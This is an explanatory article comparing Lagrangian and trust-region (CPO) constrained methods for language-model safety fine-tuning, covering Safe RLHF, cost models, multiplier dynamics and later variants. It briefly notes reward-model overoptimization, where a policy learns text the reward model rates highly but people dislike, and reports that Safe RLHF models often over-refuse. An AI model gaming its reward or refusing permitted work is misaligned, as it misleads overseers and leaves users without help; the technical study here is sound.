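# Why language-model safety fine-tuning uses Lagrangian rather than trust-region constrained methods

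## Training for helpfulness under a limit on harm: the two families of methods

Safety fine-tuning is a late stage of training that makes a language model less likely to produce harmful text. This goal conflicts with helpfulness, since a model could avoid harm by refusing every request. Some developers therefore treat the task as a constrained optimization problem, in which they make responses as helpful as possible while keeping a measured amount of harm under a stated limit. The best-known example, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on harm that rises while the model is over the limit and falls while it is under.

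Six years earlier, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced a stricter method for simulated robots. This method, CPO, is designed to keep the model within the limit at every training update, and several later methods build on it. Language-model work has mostly used Lagrangian methods instead. Dai and colleagues do not discuss CPO as an alternative, so any explanation for this preference is an inference, and judging it takes some knowledge of how both methods work.

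### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. The policy is the rule that gives each action its probability. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and each action is a token (a word or piece of a word). *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far. Each response has a finite length and receives a single score once it is complete.

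Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) a second network provides the score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the usual procedure as follows.

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on prompts with good answers. They often keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference model.
2. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and people mark which one they prefer.
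3. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons. It assigns a number $r(x,y)$ to response $y$ on prompt $x$, and its training treats the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ as $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. Only differences between scores matter.
4. The policy writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Then the policy samples again.

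The last step maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and the KL divergence a measure of how far apart their output distributions are. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in for human preference. Under enough optimization pressure a policy ends up producing text that the reward model rates highly and people do not like.

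Constrained versions of RLHF add a cost model, a network trained on human judgments of harm. Each response then gets one score for helpfulness and another for harm, and the training method has to combine them.

### Why a limit differs from a penalty weight

The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected cost. With one cost and a limit $d$, the problem is

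$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

Both quantities are averages. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 have an average cost of −0.1, which meets a limit of zero.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a non-negotiable requirement should not be replaced by a fixed penalty, which would mean picking a weight $w$ and maximizing $J_R - wJ_C$ without the limit $d$. This is simpler, but the weight only sets how much gain in helpfulness offsets a given increase in harm. Nobody can tell from it in advance how much harm the finished model will produce. Their language-model example is a system that must give no unsafe responses. Under a fixed penalty, it may give a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, a trade that is not part of the problem statement.

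Ramirez and colleagues ran a small test in which a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average to the 70% target. Fourteen left it between roughly 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. With a Lagrange multiplier, 15 of 20 learning rates on the same grid hit the target, at 84% accuracy against 74% for the nearest penalty run. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a usable weight. But each weight tried requires a full training run, which takes far more compute for a language model than for a small classifier.

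Robot training is also sensitive to the penalty weight. In one task that Achiam and colleagues built, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

For some problems, no fixed weight gives the right answer. One example is minimizing $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$. If we instead add $w\sin x$ to the objective and drop the limit, every $w$ below 1 gives $x=\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and every $w$ above 1 gives $x=0$, which keeps $\sin x$ further below the limit than necessary.

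Ramirez and colleagues themselves raise a fair objection to hard limits, which may draw a sharper line than the problem justifies when the measured quantity is a proxy with no clear threshold. A learned harm score is certainly a proxy, and how meaningful its threshold is depends on how good the cost model is.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method keeps the convenience of a penalty and lets the training run find the weight. It rewrites the constrained problem as

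$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ plays the part of the penalty weight. If a policy is over the limit, a larger $\lambda$ makes its objective as bad as one likes, so the pressure to come back under the limit never runs out. Training alternates between two moves. The policy takes a step that improves reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Then the multiplier moves by

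$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, describes the change to an existing algorithm as minor, and that looks right. The multiplier is one number, and updating it takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition. In two small experiments by Ramirez and colleagues, the whole apparatus added about 5% and under 2% to the running time of training with a fixed penalty.

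The weak point is timing. As an invented example, suppose the limit is 10, the policy's average cost is 12, and the multiplier starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. At each update, pursuing reward adds 4 to the cost and each unit of multiplier subtracts 2, so a multiplier of 2 would hold the cost steady. In each round, the multiplier moves first and the policy follows.

| Update | Cost before | New multiplier | Change in cost | Cost after |
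|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | +2 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 3 | −2 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | −2 | 6 |

At update 1 the policy is over the limit, but the multiplier has only begun to rise, so the cost increases further. By update 3 the multiplier has reached 4, twice what it should be, and the cost falls below the limit. At update 4 the cost is still under the limit but the multiplier is still too high, so the policy loses helpfulness unnecessarily. After two more updates the cost is back at 12 and the multiplier is back at 0, and the cycle repeats. A lower learning rate makes the overshoot worse. At a rate of 0.05, the cost reaches about 22.5 before it starts to fall.

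Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain why this happens. The multiplier is a running total of past violations (control engineers call this integral control), so it peaks after the violations do. In their robot experiments, the lag was a quarter of a cycle. Building on a 1988 analysis, they write the joint motion of the policy parameters and the multiplier as the equation of a damped spring, with damping that comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. The invented example has no curvature, so it oscillates forever. A real run may settle, but the proofs that it will assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that this allows many updates over the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

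Their remedy is to let the multiplier also respond to the present violation and its trend. In the example above, adding half of the current excess to the running total gives multipliers of 2, 3 and 2, and the cost goes from 12 to 12 to 10 and stays there. The numbers happen to suit this example perfectly, which rarely happens in practice. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize such corrections because they depend heavily on tuning and seldom carry over from one task to another. They also describe lag, overshoot and persistent oscillation as defects of the classical multiplier update. Two of them worked on Safe RLHF, which brought the method to language models, so that group is aware of these defects.

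### Trust regions and PPO's clipping rule

Both families face a second difficulty, which has nothing to do with cost. An update has to rely on responses that the old policy wrote. From these the algorithm builds a surrogate, an estimate of how a new policy would score:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\rho\,\hat A\,],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\text{token})}.$$

Here $\hat A$, the advantage, measures how much better a token turned out than the policy's average at that point. The surrogate is reliable only near the old policy, as *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) explains, because the old samples carry little information about text that the old policy almost never wrote. A trust region is the neighbourhood of the old policy in which the surrogate is still reliable. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the 2015 method that CPO builds on, maximizes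 the surrogate subject to a cap $\delta$ on the average KL divergence between the old policy and the new one.

The KL penalty in RLHF differs from a trust region, although Bista calls it the trust region of RLHF. It penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model. A trust region is centered on the current policy, so it limits the size of each update but not the total distance the policy moves over training.

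TRPO's constrained step is awkward to compute. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted its reliability from ordinary gradient steps, and replaced the cap with a clipped objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\min\big(\rho\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\big].$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising a good token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 improves the objective. Raising it further does not, so the gradient from that token vanishes. For a bad token that also starts at 0.10, the improvement stops once its probability has fallen to 0.08. If a token's probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum in the objective keeps the full loss, so the gradient can still correct it. This clipped method is called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that 0 is a random policy and 1 the best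 result, PPO averaged 0.82. The same algorithm without clipping averaged −0.39, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74.

Clipping is a rough substitute for a trust region. It removes the incentive to move the policy further but doesn't prevent it, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that an update can end up arbitrarily far outside the clipping range. Qi and colleagues add that, for language in particular, the probability ratio for one sampled token is a noisy estimate of how much the whole distribution has moved. If a rare token goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio of 100 triggers clipping even though hardly any probability has shifted. A dominant token's fall from 0.99 to 0.80 shifts nearly a fifth of the total probability, but the ratio is about 0.81, so it isn't clipped.

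*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still calls PPO the dominant reinforcement learning method for language models. It describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as building on PPO. GRPO scores each response against others to the same prompt, so it needs no separate network to estimate values.

### Where the two families part

Lagrangian and trust-region methods both use multipliers and both take small steps, although their names suggest that each family does only one of these. PPO-Lagrangian keeps its updates small by clipping. When Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method, they gave the Lagrangian method an equivalent trust-region update. CPO, a trust-region method, computes Lagrange multipliers inside every step.

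A Lagrangian method keeps its multiplier from one update to the next, adjusting it slightly each time, so the multiplier reflects the history of violations, and only the policy at convergence is sure to meet the limit. Achiam and colleagues call such multipliers "stateful". CPO instead discards its multipliers after each update and solves for new ones that keep the estimated cost of the next policy within the limit.

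In the invented example, CPO brings the cost to the limit in one update and keeps it there, without overshooting or cycling. With the cost at 12 and the limit at 10, the next update has to lower the cost by 2. The change in cost is 4 minus twice the multiplier, so CPO sets the multiplier to 3. For the following update it solves again and gets 2, which leaves the cost at 10. But the example favors CPO, because it gives the exact effect of the multiplier on the cost, which a real run has to estimate from samples, and because it assumes that a drop of 2 fits inside the trust region.

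In theory, then, CPO controls harm during training better than Lagrangian methods do. Three explanations for why language-model safety work does not use it are worth testing, and more than one may be true.

One possible obstacle to using CPO on language models is their size. Achiam and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, a few thousand parameters in all, while Dai and colleagues trained a model with seven billion. CPO needs second-order information about how changes in the parameters alter the policy's outputs. TRPO needs the same information, and Yao and colleagues say this makes TRPO impractical to scale. If computation is the obstacle, a less demanding approximation of the step should be enough to make CPO attractive.

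In the robot tasks, a simple rule sets the cost at 1 whenever the robot is in an unsafe state. A language model's cost is estimated by a network trained on human opinions, so holding it exactly to a limit may be false precision. Random errors in the estimate partly cancel in a Lagrange multiplier, which sums over many batches, whereas CPO, a trust-region method, uses only the latest batch. A systematic bias, such as low cost scores for a whole category of harmful text, affects both families equally.

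Achiam and colleagues sought a guarantee for each update with machines like industrial robot arms in mind, which can damage their surroundings or hurt people while they learn. When a language model produces harmful text during training, the text goes to a scoring network, and the public uses only the finished model. It might therefore be enough for the limit to hold at the end of training. That argument fails if training stops before the multiplier has settled, or if exceeding the limit for a while permanently affects the final model.

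## What constrained RLHF papers did and the reasons they gave

Dai and colleagues don't give any of these explanations, but there is some evidence of their reasons. Two of them had earlier published objections to CPO, and several other groups that later changed Safe RLHF explained why.

### A harm score with a meaningful zero

Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organized answer, while another refuses and explains the legal risks. Picking the better response requires weighing helpfulness against harm, and people weigh them differently. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers judge the two separately. The crowdworkers first labeled each question-and-answer pair, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. They then ranked the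 responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) released *BeaverTails*, a dataset labeled in this way, as a companion to the Safe RLHF project. It has 333,963 safety labels covering 99,734 different question-and-answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two qualities. Crowdworkers agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.68% of the time but on which of two responses was more harmful only 60.91% of the time, so the yes-or-no label is the more dependable signal of harm.

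Safe RLHF needs that label for another reason too. Since only differences between a reward model's scores matter, a limit of zero on such scores would be meaningless. Dai and colleagues fix the zero point by adding two terms to the cost model's loss. For a pair in which people judged response $y_a$ more harmful than $y_b$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_a)-C(y_b)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_a\,C(y_a)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_b\,C(y_b)\big),$$

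where $C$ is the cost score and $s$ is $+1$ for a response labeled unsafe and $-1$ for one labeled safe. The first term teaches the model which response is worse. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. An unsafe response with a score of +2 adds about 0.13 to the loss through its label, and the same response with a score of −2 adds about 2.13.

Dai and colleagues interpret the label as a comparison with an imaginary response that has a cost of zero, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. On that reading, people would have about a 5% chance of calling a response with a score of −3 unsafe. On test data, the cost models gave 85% to 96% of responses a score with the correct sign, depending on the round of training. Training reduced harm much less when they used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost instead.

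### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues originally wanted the cost to satisfy $C(x,y)\le 0$ for every prompt and every response the model might give. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead, with a limit they could set below zero to leave a margin.

The margin helps, but it doesn't restore the original goal of keeping every response's cost below zero, since a low average can still include a few very harmful responses. Using an average also gives no reason to prefer a multiplier over CPO, because CPO constrains an expected cost too. Meeting the original goal would require a different method from either.

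### The training loss and the multiplier

With the average in place, Dai and colleagues have an ordinary constrained problem, and they solve it with PPO-Lagrangian. They make two changes to the textbook version. One is to divide the policy's objective by $1+\lambda$:

$$\frac{(\text{reward objective})-\lambda\,(\text{cost objective})}{1+\lambda}.$$

Dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to one. At $\lambda=1$ each weight is 50%, and at $\lambda=9$ the reward's weight is 10% and the cost's is 90%. Without the division, a rising multiplier would also make the gradient larger, so the policy would take its biggest steps when it was furthest over the limit.

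Dai and colleagues adjust the KL penalty, which holds the policy near the reference model, so that its weight after this division doesn't depend on the multiplier. They subtract half of the penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. The combined penalty then has a weight of $\beta/2$, or 0.05 with their setting of $\beta=0.1$.

The published formula for the cost objective reuses PPO's minimum, which suits a quantity that training should increase. When the quantity is a cost, the formula keeps lowering a harmful token's probability after it has fallen below the clipping range, and stops correcting it once it has risen above that range. If the training code followed the formula, clipping did not limit changes that reduced cost. The formula may just be a mistake in the write-up.

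The other change concerns the multiplier, which moves on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the multiplier's learning rate, and the bracket is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Suppose $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=0.04$ and the average cost exceeds the limit by 2. The logarithm of $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.08, so the new multiplier is about 1.083. The plain rule would give 1.08, so the two rules hardly differ here.

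The two update rules differ a great deal when the multiplier is small, because the step in $\ln\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda$. With the same excess of 2, one update raises a multiplier of 0.1 only to 0.1008, and reaching 1 takes more than a hundred updates, compared with 12 under the plain rule. Dai and colleagues write that the multiplier rapidly reflects any change in harm. That seems right when the multiplier is near or above 1, but if it has shrunk during a long safe stretch, a policy that then turns harmful would be penalized very little at first. Dai and colleagues also estimate the average cost with a moving average over recent outputs, which smooths out noise but adds some further delay.

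Their main settings changed from round to round:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier learning rate | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| PPO clip range | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on ordinary supervised training | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The clip range of 0.1 means that PPO stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by 10%, half the range in the earlier example. The other rows suggest some hand-tuning, which would fit a warning in OmniSafe's documentation that Lagrangian algorithms are sensitive to the starting multiplier and its learning rate. If either is too large, reward falls, and if they are too small, the policy may break the limit.

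### Results over three rounds

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, which could follow instructions but had little safety training. In each round they collected responses from the latest model, had crowdworkers judge them, trained a new reward model and a new cost model, and then ran PPO-Lagrangian. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the current model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added these prompts to the training set.

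Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the model's responses after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons.

These large gains come from the whole procedure, including three rounds of fresh labels and adversarial prompts, so they don't show how much the multiplier contributed. To test that, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed penalty weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and had GPT-4 compare each model with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the goals better, but not as well as Safe RLHF did.

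This is decent evidence that an adaptive weight beats a badly chosen fixed one, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight would work, since Dai and colleagues tested no values between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. It has no bearing on CPO, which they didn't run.

### The reasons on record

Dai and colleagues justify the multiplier briefly. They write that it can adapt the balance between two conflicting goals during training, whereas developers who combine scores with fixed weights have to set the weights by hand and will struggle to move quickly to new applications. They credit their constrained formulation to a 2017 paper by Yinlam Chow and others on reinforcement learning with limits on risk. They don't cite CPO, which appeared the same year.

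They can hardly have been unaware of it. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, had proposed a projection method, CUP, as an improvement on CPO and its relatives. Jiaming Ji and Juntao Dai are authors of that paper, and Dai and colleagues list both among the four equal first authors of Safe RLHF. (The preprint gives Dai's first name as Josef, with the same e-mail address.)

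Yang and colleagues objected that CPO replaces the true objective and constraint with simplified approximations, and that no theory bounds the resulting error. They also objected that CPO needs the inverse of the Fisher matrix, so every update takes a lot of computation when the problem has many dimensions. They were writing about simulated control tasks, and a language model has far more parameters. Computation is therefore the explanation for CPO's absence with the best support in the authors' own writing.

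The Fisher matrix can't be the whole explanation, though. Ji and Dai had worked with Yang and colleagues on CUP, a constrained method designed to avoid that matrix and run on ordinary gradients, but Safe RLHF doesn't use CUP either. Ji and Dai must have had some other reason not to use it, or seen no need for anything beyond a Lagrange multiplier.

Dai and colleagues may have chosen a Lagrangian method because it was convenient. They took their training procedure from earlier RLHF work at OpenAI, which already used PPO, and adding a multiplier to PPO is a small change. OmniSafe's developers also describe Lagrangian methods as easy to understand, scalable and compatible with many algorithms. Neither source shows that convenience was the reason for the choice.

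Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) also used Lagrange multipliers, but for a different reason. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* deals with systems that add up several reward models, each for a different aspect of quality. They found that the score at which each reward model stops being a good guide depends on how the models correlate with one another. They therefore constrained each score to its useful range, using Lagrange multipliers as the weights on the different models.

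*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a later implementation with a single reward model. It keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring its reward to reach a target. The researchers choose the target from an earlier run without a KL penalty, where they watch how scores from a more trusted "gold" model change as the reward rises. The paper cites CPO among existing approaches to safe reinforcement learning, then adopts Lagrangian relaxation as "one popular approach" without saying why it is preferable.

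Dai and colleagues wanted to balance helpfulness against harm, and Moskovitz and colleagues wanted to keep the policy from over-optimizing several reward models. Both groups present the Lagrange multiplier as a way to find weights that nobody knows how to set by hand. The obvious alternative for that purpose is a fixed weight, and they hardly discuss whether the policy stays within its limits after each update. This, more than any judgment of CPO's merits, may be why they don't discuss CPO.

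### Complaints about PPO-Lagrangian

Other groups soon found fault with Safe RLHF, and their complaints are a useful check on what practitioners cared about. Several replaced PPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a model straight from human comparisons. It rests on a formula for the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

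Rearranging the formula gives the reward of a response in terms of how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the reference model is. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or new responses during training.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, object that PPO-Lagrangian takes a lot of compute and has the instability of reinforcement learning. Their method, C-DPO, keeps the Lagrange multiplier but replaces PPO with DPO. For a given $\lambda$, it scores existing responses by reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, generates new preference labels from those scores, and runs DPO on them. It then measures the average cost of the resulting model, adjusts $\lambda$, and repeats the process. Finally, it picks the model with the highest reward among those under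 the cost limit. C-DPO runs on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory, but it still depends on trained reward and cost models.

Liu and colleagues tested it on 2,000 prompts with five responses each, under a cost limit of zero. Beaver-v1 is the model from the first round of Safe RLHF.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 |
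| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, $\lambda=1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, $\lambda=0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Beaver-v1 is far below the limit on these prompts, which lowers its reward, while C-DPO with a multiplier of 0.4 is just under the limit and much more helpful. The difference may partly reflect the starting models, since C-DPO started from Llama 2 and Beaver-v1 from a model based on the older Llama 1.

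The last row also shows that a limit on average cost guarantees little about individual responses. Liu and colleagues report a mean cost of −0.58 with a spread of ±16.70. If the costs followed a bell curve, close to half of the responses would score as unsafe even though the model met its limit.

Liu and colleagues list both trust-region methods with safety constraints and Lagrangian methods in their survey of earlier work, but they don't explain why they chose a Lagrange multiplier.

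Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, go further and stop updating the multiplier altogether. They call Safe RLHF complex and unstable, and add that it often produces models that refuse too much. Their method, SACPO, exploits a property of the formula above. With a cost in the objective, the best policy is

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp(r/\beta)\big]\,\exp(-\lambda c/\beta).$$

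The part in square brackets is the best policy for helpfulness alone. Developers can therefore train for helpfulness first, then use the result as the reference model when training for safety with a KL coefficient of $\beta/\lambda$. For example, the original model might be equally likely to give a detailed answer or a refusal. If training for helpfulness multiplies the odds of the detailed answer by 4 and training for safety divides them by 8, the odds end up at 1 to 2 whichever training comes first.

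Wachi and colleagues argue against adjusting $\lambda$ during training, because measurements of a language model's performance are too noisy and inconsistent to guide the adjustment. They try several fixed values instead. In a variant, they train one model for helpfulness and another with a deliberately large weight on safety, then average the two models' parameters in different proportions. Starting from Alpaca-7B and using data comparable to Safe RLHF's first round, their method, SACPO, beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge.

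Noise is a bigger problem for CPO than for a multiplier because CPO relies only on the latest batch. A signal that is too noisy for a multiplier is therefore even less suitable for CPO.

Memory is the main complaint of Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. Safe RLHF and C-DPO both train three models: one for reward, one for cost, and the policy. Du and colleagues need two. They first train a model for helpfulness with ordinary DPO, and its probabilities then supply the reward. If $\pi$ is the best policy for reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, the cost of a response must be

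$$c=\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big)+\text{a constant},$$

and the constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The second model can therefore learn directly from human comparisons of harm, while the multiplier keeps adjusting. Du and colleagues object that SACPO requires the right multiplier in advance. In their tests the new method did better than SACPO and about as well as its averaging variant.

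CPO would resolve few of these complaints because it also samples new responses during training and needs separate estimates of reward and cost. Researchers who found that PPO-Lagrangian needed too much compute or memory, or was too noisy, had no reason to try CPO instead.

The exception is instability in the multiplier, which a per-update constraint might fix. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which the Safe RLHF group extended the method to models that take both images and text, reports that plain multiplier updates could make the model collapse. The group solved the problem by capping the multiplier. In the run they show, the multiplier climbed quickly to the cap, stayed there while harmful responses became rarer, oscillated, and then fell to zero. Its starting value made little difference to the finished model, whereas the choice of a fixed weight mattered a great deal,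 and extreme fixed weights produced gibberish.

Bounding the multiplier is a very easy fix, but it weakens the guarantee that the policy will meet the limit on harm. Once the multiplier reaches its bound, the penalty weight on harmful responses stops growing, and a policy that gains enough reward from them could stay over the limit indefinitely. So even when the multiplier caused the problem, researchers who had published a projection method chose to accept the weaker guarantee and keep the simpler algorithm.

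### Commercial laboratories

Most of this work used models of about seven billion parameters, and it covers researchers who had already decided to impose a limit. It does not establish whether the companies behind widely used models impose one. The papers' descriptions of those companies' practice are second-hand and date from 2023. Dai and colleagues cite Llama 2, Meta's open model of that year, as an example of developers adjusting the weights on different scores by hand. Ji, Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with safety-related prompts and rule-based reward models, which score responses against written rules. Neither description includes a limit on harm or a multiplier that enforces it.

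Practice may well have changed since then, so we can't tell from these accounts how common constrained RLHF is in commercial training today. If companies still combine safety and helpfulness scores with hand-set weights, they aren't using Lagrangian methods or CPO, and the computation a Fisher matrix requires would not explain why they use neither.

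## How a trust-region method computes one update and what it guarantees

CPO has to choose a next policy that stays within the cost limit without first running it. It therefore has to predict that policy's cost, and its guarantee is a bound on the prediction's error.

### Predicting the next policy's cost

In the robot tasks, $J_C(\pi)$ is a discounted total. A cost incurred $t$ steps into a run is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost of 1 at every step gives a total of $1/(1-\gamma)=100$.

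Write $\pi_k$ for the current policy and $\pi$ for a candidate to replace it. The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra cost to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following the current policy there. An identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002 gives the exact difference in cost between the two policies:

$$J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi_k)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big].$$

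This average is over the states the candidate would visit, but nobody has run it yet. The surrogate therefore uses the states the current policy visited and adjusts only for the change in action probabilities.

In an invented example, a robot works near an edge. Under the current policy, it walks up to the edge in 10% of runs, and once there it falls 10% of the time. If a fall costs 1, the expected cost is 0.01 (ignoring discounting). A candidate policy doubles both probabilities, so its true expected cost is 0.04, but the surrogate gives only 0.03. The surrogate adds 0.01 for the extra visits to the edge at the old risk of falling, and 0.01 for the extra risk of falling at the old number of visits. It leaves out the 0.01 that comes from the extra risk on the extra visits.

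*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proves that the surrogate's error always comes from runs in which the two policies act differently more than once. The surrogate correctly values the first difference but leaves out the effect of any later ones. If the policies rarely act differently, runs with two or more differences are rarer still, so the error is small for small updates.

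Achiam and colleagues turn this into a ceiling on the candidate's cost:

$$J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi_k)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\;+\;\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k}\big[D_{TV}(\pi,\pi_k)\big].$$

The first term is the surrogate, and the second is an upper bound on its error. $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in a state. The constant $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the candidate's actions. The proof shows that the surrogate's error is at most $\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$ times the mismatch between the states that the two policies visit, and that this mismatch is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average $D_{TV}$.

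The earlier bound for TRPO used the largest distance between the old and new policies in any state. A batch of samples is enough to estimate the average distance over visited states, but not this maximum.

### From the bound to a solvable problem

A cautious update would keep the whole upper bound on cost, including the error term, within the limit. Achiam and colleagues show that if the first policy meets the limit, such updates never exceed it or lower the reward. They don't use this method because the steps would be too small. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_C=1$, a policy whose cost is one unit below the limit could move by a KL divergence of only about $5\times10^{-9}$, even if the surrogate predicted no change in cost. In their experiments they allowed 0.01, about two million times as much.

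Schulman and colleagues had run into the same obstacle with TRPO. Their theory required a penalty on KL divergence with a weight of $4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage of any action. This weight is 39,600 for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$. They replaced the penalty with a cap $\delta$ on the average KL divergence across states, although the theory required controlling it in every state. They could compare the average cap with a per-state cap only on a small pole-balancing task, where learning was somewhat slower with the per-state cap.

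CPO makes the same trade. It drops the error term from the cost constraint and relies on the cap to keep the error small:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}[A(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}[A_C(s,a)]\le d,\qquad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The bar over KL marks an average over states that the current policy visits.

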